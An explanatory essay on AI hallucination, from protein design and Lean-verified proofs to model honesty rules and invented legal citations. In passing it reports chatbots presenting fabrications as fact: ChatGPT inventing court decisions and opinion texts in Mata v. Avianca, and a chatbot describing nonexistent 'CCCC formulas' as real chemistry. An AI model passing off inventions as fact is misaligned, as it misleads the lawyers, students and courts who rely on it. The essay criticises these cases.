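GeekWire reported that the name came from DeepDream, a Google program whose makers called its altered photographs hallucinations. Anishchenko said in the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021) that "these new proteins are just what a computer dreams up". Mjolsness used the word similarly in 1986 for a network that also turned random input into a plausible pattern, in that case a fingerprint.

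### Designing proteins that do something

A protein that folds may still be useless. In *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning*, researchers therefore narrowed their search for enzymes that produce light. They started from 2,000 natural proteins of one family instead of random sequences, and they scored candidates on how well they kept that family's core shape as well as on the network's confidence. In the terms used for text, they gave the generator a reference that fixed part of the output and left the rest open.

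Many drugs and diagnostic tests need a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target. Earlier methods combined large libraries of small proteins with calculations based on physics, and *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts their success rates at generally below 1% or 0.01%, depending on the target. BindCraft, published in 2025, replaced much of this with hallucination. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes its three stages:

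1. **Hallucination.** BindCraft starts from a random sequence and uses AlphaFold2, a more accurate structure predictor than trRosetta, to predict how it would sit against the target. It calculates how altering the sequence would change the score, which is more efficient than trying random changes.
2. **Redesign.** A second network replaces amino acids away from the binding surface, to make the protein easier to produce and more soluble.
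3. **Filtering.** A version of AlphaFold2 that has never seen complexes of several proteins predicts the structure again. BindCraft discards designs if this prediction is uncertain or differs too much from the first.

According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, the developers report that between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested in the laboratory worked, depending on the target. These percentages exclude designs that the filters had already rejected. That is reasonable for a biologist deciding how many proteins to order, but it means the percentages don't measure the share of the network's hallucinations that were sound.

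Computational checks are also less independent than laboratory tests, where a protein that doesn't bind will fail no matter how many predictors scored it highly. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* reports that hallucination methods have so far done better at designing binders than models trained to generate them directly. It mentions the hypothesis that part of this lead arises because similar predictors both guide the search and filter the results. Designs optimized to score well on a predictor will tend to pass a filter that uses the same predictor. The same problem weakens summarization studies in which one model supplies the training reward and is later used to evaluate hallucination.

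In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general-purpose language models can do some of this work by reasoning and writing code. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result should be credited to the whole system. UA.News, summarizing a report in Nature, said about 11% of the designs bound.

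An 11% success rate would make a chatbot worthless for answering factual questions, but a laboratory can use a generator with that rate because it tests every design and discards the failures. If each design had an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time. At a rate of 0.01%, the laboratory would need about 23,000 designs for the same chance. These figures are only a rough guide because real designs for one target tend to succeed or fail together, but they show why a generator that is usually wrong can still be valuable when testing is cheap.

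A binding test shows whether a protein binds its target, but a protein that does can also clump together with copies of itself. The test alone can't establish whether the protein would be safe as a drug.

### Proofs that a program can check

Checking takes less work in mathematics than in biology. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel verifies every step.

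To prove, for example, that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model must show that if a = 2k and b = 2m for whole numbers k and m, then a + b = 2n for some whole number n. It has to supply n and a justification. If it proposes n = k + m, the kernel can confirm that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). If it proposes n = k × m, the equation doesn't hold in general and the kernel rejects the proof.

The proof checker's result does not depend on whether the model reasoned carefully, guessed, or tried a thousand wrong ideas first. The model can therefore generate freely, because false proofs use computing time but the checker rejects them. Checking also gets around one obstacle to error-free answers. No program can always determine whether a mathematical statement has a proof, but a program can check a finished proof in a finite number of steps.

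OpenAI released ten results in August 2026. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments. People then prepared manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* sets out what a reader still has to examine in such a release:

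- **Axioms.** Lean's main mathematical library rests on three standard assumptions. A file that adds others is assuming something it should perhaps have proved. A built-in command lists every assumption behind a theorem.
- **Shortcuts.** A placeholder called "sorry" lets Lean accept a file with a step missing, and some commands hand part of the checking to other software.
- **The statement.** The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture in the paper's title.

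noze found no added axioms, missing steps or such commands in the ten main files. The third item is harder because no program flags a failure. Suppose someone formalizing the theorem about even numbers defined "even" as "twice some real number". Every whole number would then be even, since 3 is twice 1.5. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the theorem would be true but no longer about even numbers.

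The established distinction between faithfulness and factuality applies here. The Lean theorem is true, but it may not be faithful to the question a mathematician asked. The certificate also doesn't cover the manuscript's prose, so checking the proof wouldn't reveal a wrong remark about who first posed the problem.

In October 2026 OpenAI released far more material, 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's November post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. That leaves about 400 for human readers to check.

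The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) reflect only errors that someone found within a day and that were serious enough for withdrawal, so 0.4% isn't the collection's error rate. Proofs that passed the checker are correct as formally stated, so any remaining errors of reasoning should be concentrated among the papers without code.

*New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the released work addresses about 9% of them. That is extraordinary coverage for research mathematics, where nobody would expect a result on every problem. Chatbot users, however, expect an answer to nearly every question, and most of their questions have no equivalent of Lean to check the answers.

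### Fiction and sincere assertion

A story doesn't need to be tested in a laboratory, because its reader knows that it is a story. Developers' written rules for their models depend on this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, which are statements the model puts forward as true. Brainstorming, arguing an assigned side and playing a role the user has set up don't count as lying. Neither does explaining what a religious teaching means to its believers, since the context makes clear that the model isn't endorsing it.

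OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also permits personas and interactive fiction when a user asks for them, and treats them separately from its rule against misleading people. For factual questions, it ranks admitting uncertainty above giving a confident answer that may be wrong.

These rules classify invention by what the user asked for, so they fit the cases better than a general ban on unsupported statements would. But a sincerity rule mainly prohibits lying, and a model can be sincere and wrong. When a model gives a false birthday that it learned as true, only the rules on uncertainty apply, and they help only if the model has some internal sign that it might be mistaken.

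A conversation can also move between fiction and fact. Suppose the novelist writing about Ada, the lighthouse keeper, asks for a scene in which Ada fills the lamp with whale oil, then asks, "Did they really use that?" The scene only had to fit the story, but the question is about history, so the model's answer has to match the historical record, although nothing in the layout of the chat marks the change.

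Text marked as invented can also lose that marking later. A law student who asks for a made-up judgment for a mock trial gets what they requested, and everyone there knows it is invented. If another student finds the file and cites the judgment in a real brief, the same text becomes a false claim about a court.

### The proposal of "valuable hallucinations"

Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, argue that developers should keep some unrequested inventions too. They define a valuable hallucination as a proposition that isn't currently real but could be realized. If p is the set of propositions about reality as it is and q is the set of realizable ones, the valuable hallucinations are

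¬p ∩ q

One of their examples is a design for a building that doesn't exist but that someone could build. The idea describes what happened with the proteins quite well. But a drawing of a proposed building doesn't imply that the building exists, so under most definitions it isn't a hallucination.

Their definition is also too broad. "The capital of France is Lyon" is false now, but the French government could make it true by moving there, so it counts as a valuable hallucination. Yet it would inspire nobody and would mislead a child doing homework. Chen and Wang suggest that human feedback should determine value, so the formula itself leaves out the most important criterion.

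Chen and Wang's main example shows the danger more clearly. A user asks a chatbot to explain the use of "CCCC formulas" in chemistry, which don't appear in the scientific literature. The chatbot replies that the letters typically stand for "Concentration, Composition, Cross-Interaction, and Curvature", then connects the formulas with real methods for predicting how mixtures behave, such as the Wilson equation. Chen and Wang consider the answer valuable because it is internally consistent and could suggest new research.

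The user asked what CCCC formulas are, and the reply presented an invention as established chemistry. The real methods included in the reply make the invention harder to spot. A student might put CCCC formulas in an essay, and a researcher might spend an afternoon looking for the original paper. If the chatbot had written, "I can't find any CCCC formulas, but here are four ideas that the letters could stand for", the researcher would have got the same ideas without being misled.

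Chen and Wang also tested Qwen2.5 on 450 questions from HalluQA, a Chinese benchmark that includes many misleading questions. They first used a plain prompt, then one that asked the model to give its reasoning, a confidence level and supporting information, and to make its answer agree with the facts.

| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hallucination | 326 | 349 |
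| Hallucinations judged valuable | 8 | 8 |
| Other hallucinations | 116 | 93 |

The reported share of hallucinations that were valuable rose from 6.45% to 7.92% because the total number of hallucinations fell from 124 to 101. The number of valuable ones stayed at eight, or 1.8% of all answers.

On the more favorable reading, the prompt removed 23 useless errors without reducing the number of useful ones. But there are only eight cases, so that conclusion would change if one annotator changed their mind. Chen and Wang acknowledge that judging value is subjective and that they tested a single model on one set of questions.

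They also compared the confidence that Qwen2.5 stated with the quality of each answer, scoring accurate answers 2, valuable hallucinations 1 and other hallucinations 0. The correlation was 0.009, or practically none, so the stated confidence would not have helped a user separate facts from ideas. Newer models may do better, but keeping hallucinations for their value requires a reliable way to label them, and stated confidence did not provide one in this experiment.

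### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger with an injury claim used ChatGPT for legal research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that don't exist, with invented quotations, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

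The lawyers had asked for real precedents, and the output looked like them. When challenged, they produced more text from the same source as the error. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. BindCraft at least checks its output with a second predictor that was trained differently, and then in a laboratory.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database of court cases involving hallucinated material in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The outcomes range from a warning to a dismissed appeal.

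The entries also cover more than citations. In a Dutch tax case, the owner of a Ferrari 812 Superfast offered ChatGPT's list of ten supposedly comparable cars as evidence of the car's value. The court objected that nobody had checked whether an average buyer would consider them comparable. In New York, an expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot to check calculations of damages but couldn't remember the prompts. The court tried Copilot itself and got different results. Most definitions of hallucination would have to be broadened somewhat to cover either case.

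### Fabricated, misquoted and misstated

Charlotin's labels for the content of a filing separate fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented ones. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that the database also identifies outdated uses of cases that other rulings have since overturned. Whether these errors are intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what the user gave the model:

| Error | Full decision in the prompt | No decision in the prompt | How to catch it |
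|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | Impossible, as there is no decision | Extrinsic | Look up the case |
| False quotation | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Search the decision for the words |
| Misstated ruling | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Read the decision |

These labels use the source sense of "extrinsic". A false quotation attributes words to the court, so if the prompt contained the complete decision, the quotation contradicts it. If the prompt contained only an excerpt, the quotation would be extrinsic again, because the words might appear elsewhere in the decision. Court decisions rarely reproduce the prompt, so nobody can sort most of the database this way.

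The training sense has a different difficulty. ChatGPT's invented decisions in *Mata* conflicted with its training data, or at least had no support there. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, has since been named in the judge's ruling and in commentary on the case. A newer model's training data may well include the name many times, always in texts explaining that the case is fake. Anyone who searched that data for the name alone would wrongly conclude that it supported the case's existence.

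If a model cites a ruling as good law, but the ruling was overturned after the model's training data ended, the error isn't a hallucination by Bang and colleagues' definition. It resembles their example of a model that still names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. A lawyer who relies on the ruling can still harm the client's case.

Sorting errors by type helps in choosing a check. In *Grant v. City of Long Beach*, a federal appeals court struck a brief and dismissed the appeal. Charlotin lists two fabricated cases and 13 misrepresented ones. A program that only confirmed that each case existed would have caught two of the 15. Catching the other 13 required someone to read the decisions and notice, for instance, that cases cited about removing children from their parents had nothing to do with that subject.

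A correction can turn one kind of error in the table into another. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, opponents pointed out that a brief contained invented quotations attributed to real cases. A day later, the lawyer admitted rewriting parts of it with AI and not checking the cited cases, and submitted a new version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the rulings. A search for false quotations would miss these remaining errors. Brinsa adds that the court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

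In another case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a filing. The lawyer told Claude to fix the errors, then filed the result without reviewing it. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the filing still had seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course.

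A legal document can state the law correctly but misrepresent the cases it cites. In *Thomas v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, the US Tax Court struck out a memorandum that misrepresented three cases, but noted that its statements of the law were accurate. Similarly, a chatbot might correctly answer "Florida" but add "according to NASA's records" without having seen any. Conversely, Nadia Hicks of the Free Law Project, which publishes court records, warns in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) about AI-written arguments that subtly hurt the client. Such an argument could be free of hallucination under every definition.

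### What court cases can't show about rates

Charlotin's count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many filings used AI and how many of those contained errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That may be right about the burden on courts, but a lawyer can't infer from it how likely an unchecked AI draft is to contain a fake case.

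Cases seem to be declining in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. This is plausible, since the newest models almost never made up references in a Stanford study that Gubailovsky describes in TechInsider. AI use in legal work also seems to be growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings involve AI and fewer cases result, the rate of cases per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen.

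But the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. At the end of December 2025, the database had only 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). So Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older cases since then, and will probably add more from 2026. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them. And if models now invent fewer cases but still misstate real ones, a larger share of the remaining errors will go unnoticed.

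Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. These counts don't show that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI. Entries involving lawyers also rose from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

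The database also cannot be used to rank chatbots. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". About 57 entries mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude, but ChatGPT could appear more often simply because it has more users. Between 30 and 40 entries name products sold specifically to lawyers.

Some entries may not involve AI. In one Israeli case, the lawyer said he had written the false summaries himself after reading the decisions. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that inclusion in a separate British collection doesn't establish that anyone used AI. In that collection, 64% of entries concern people without lawyers, but Lee says such percentages describe the collection, not how often each group makes mistakes. Lee expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now but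 still considers it significant.

Measuring how often hallucination occurs requires a sample that isn't limited to cases where someone was caught. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the researchers' test questions. These rates don't measure how often hallucinations appear in court filings, and the products have probably changed since.

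Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, comes closer to measuring ordinary use. Yin audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for cited works that don't exist. Such citations rose sharply after researchers widely adopted language models. A conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated citations, spread across many papers and more common in fields that took up AI quickly.

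Dividing that number by 111 million gives 0.13%, but this would be too low as a rate for 2025 because the 111 million include references from other years. It would also mix papers written with and without AI. Still, an audit like this can find errors that no editor or reader reported, and it found many. Preprint moderation and journal publication had caught only a fraction of the nonexistent references.
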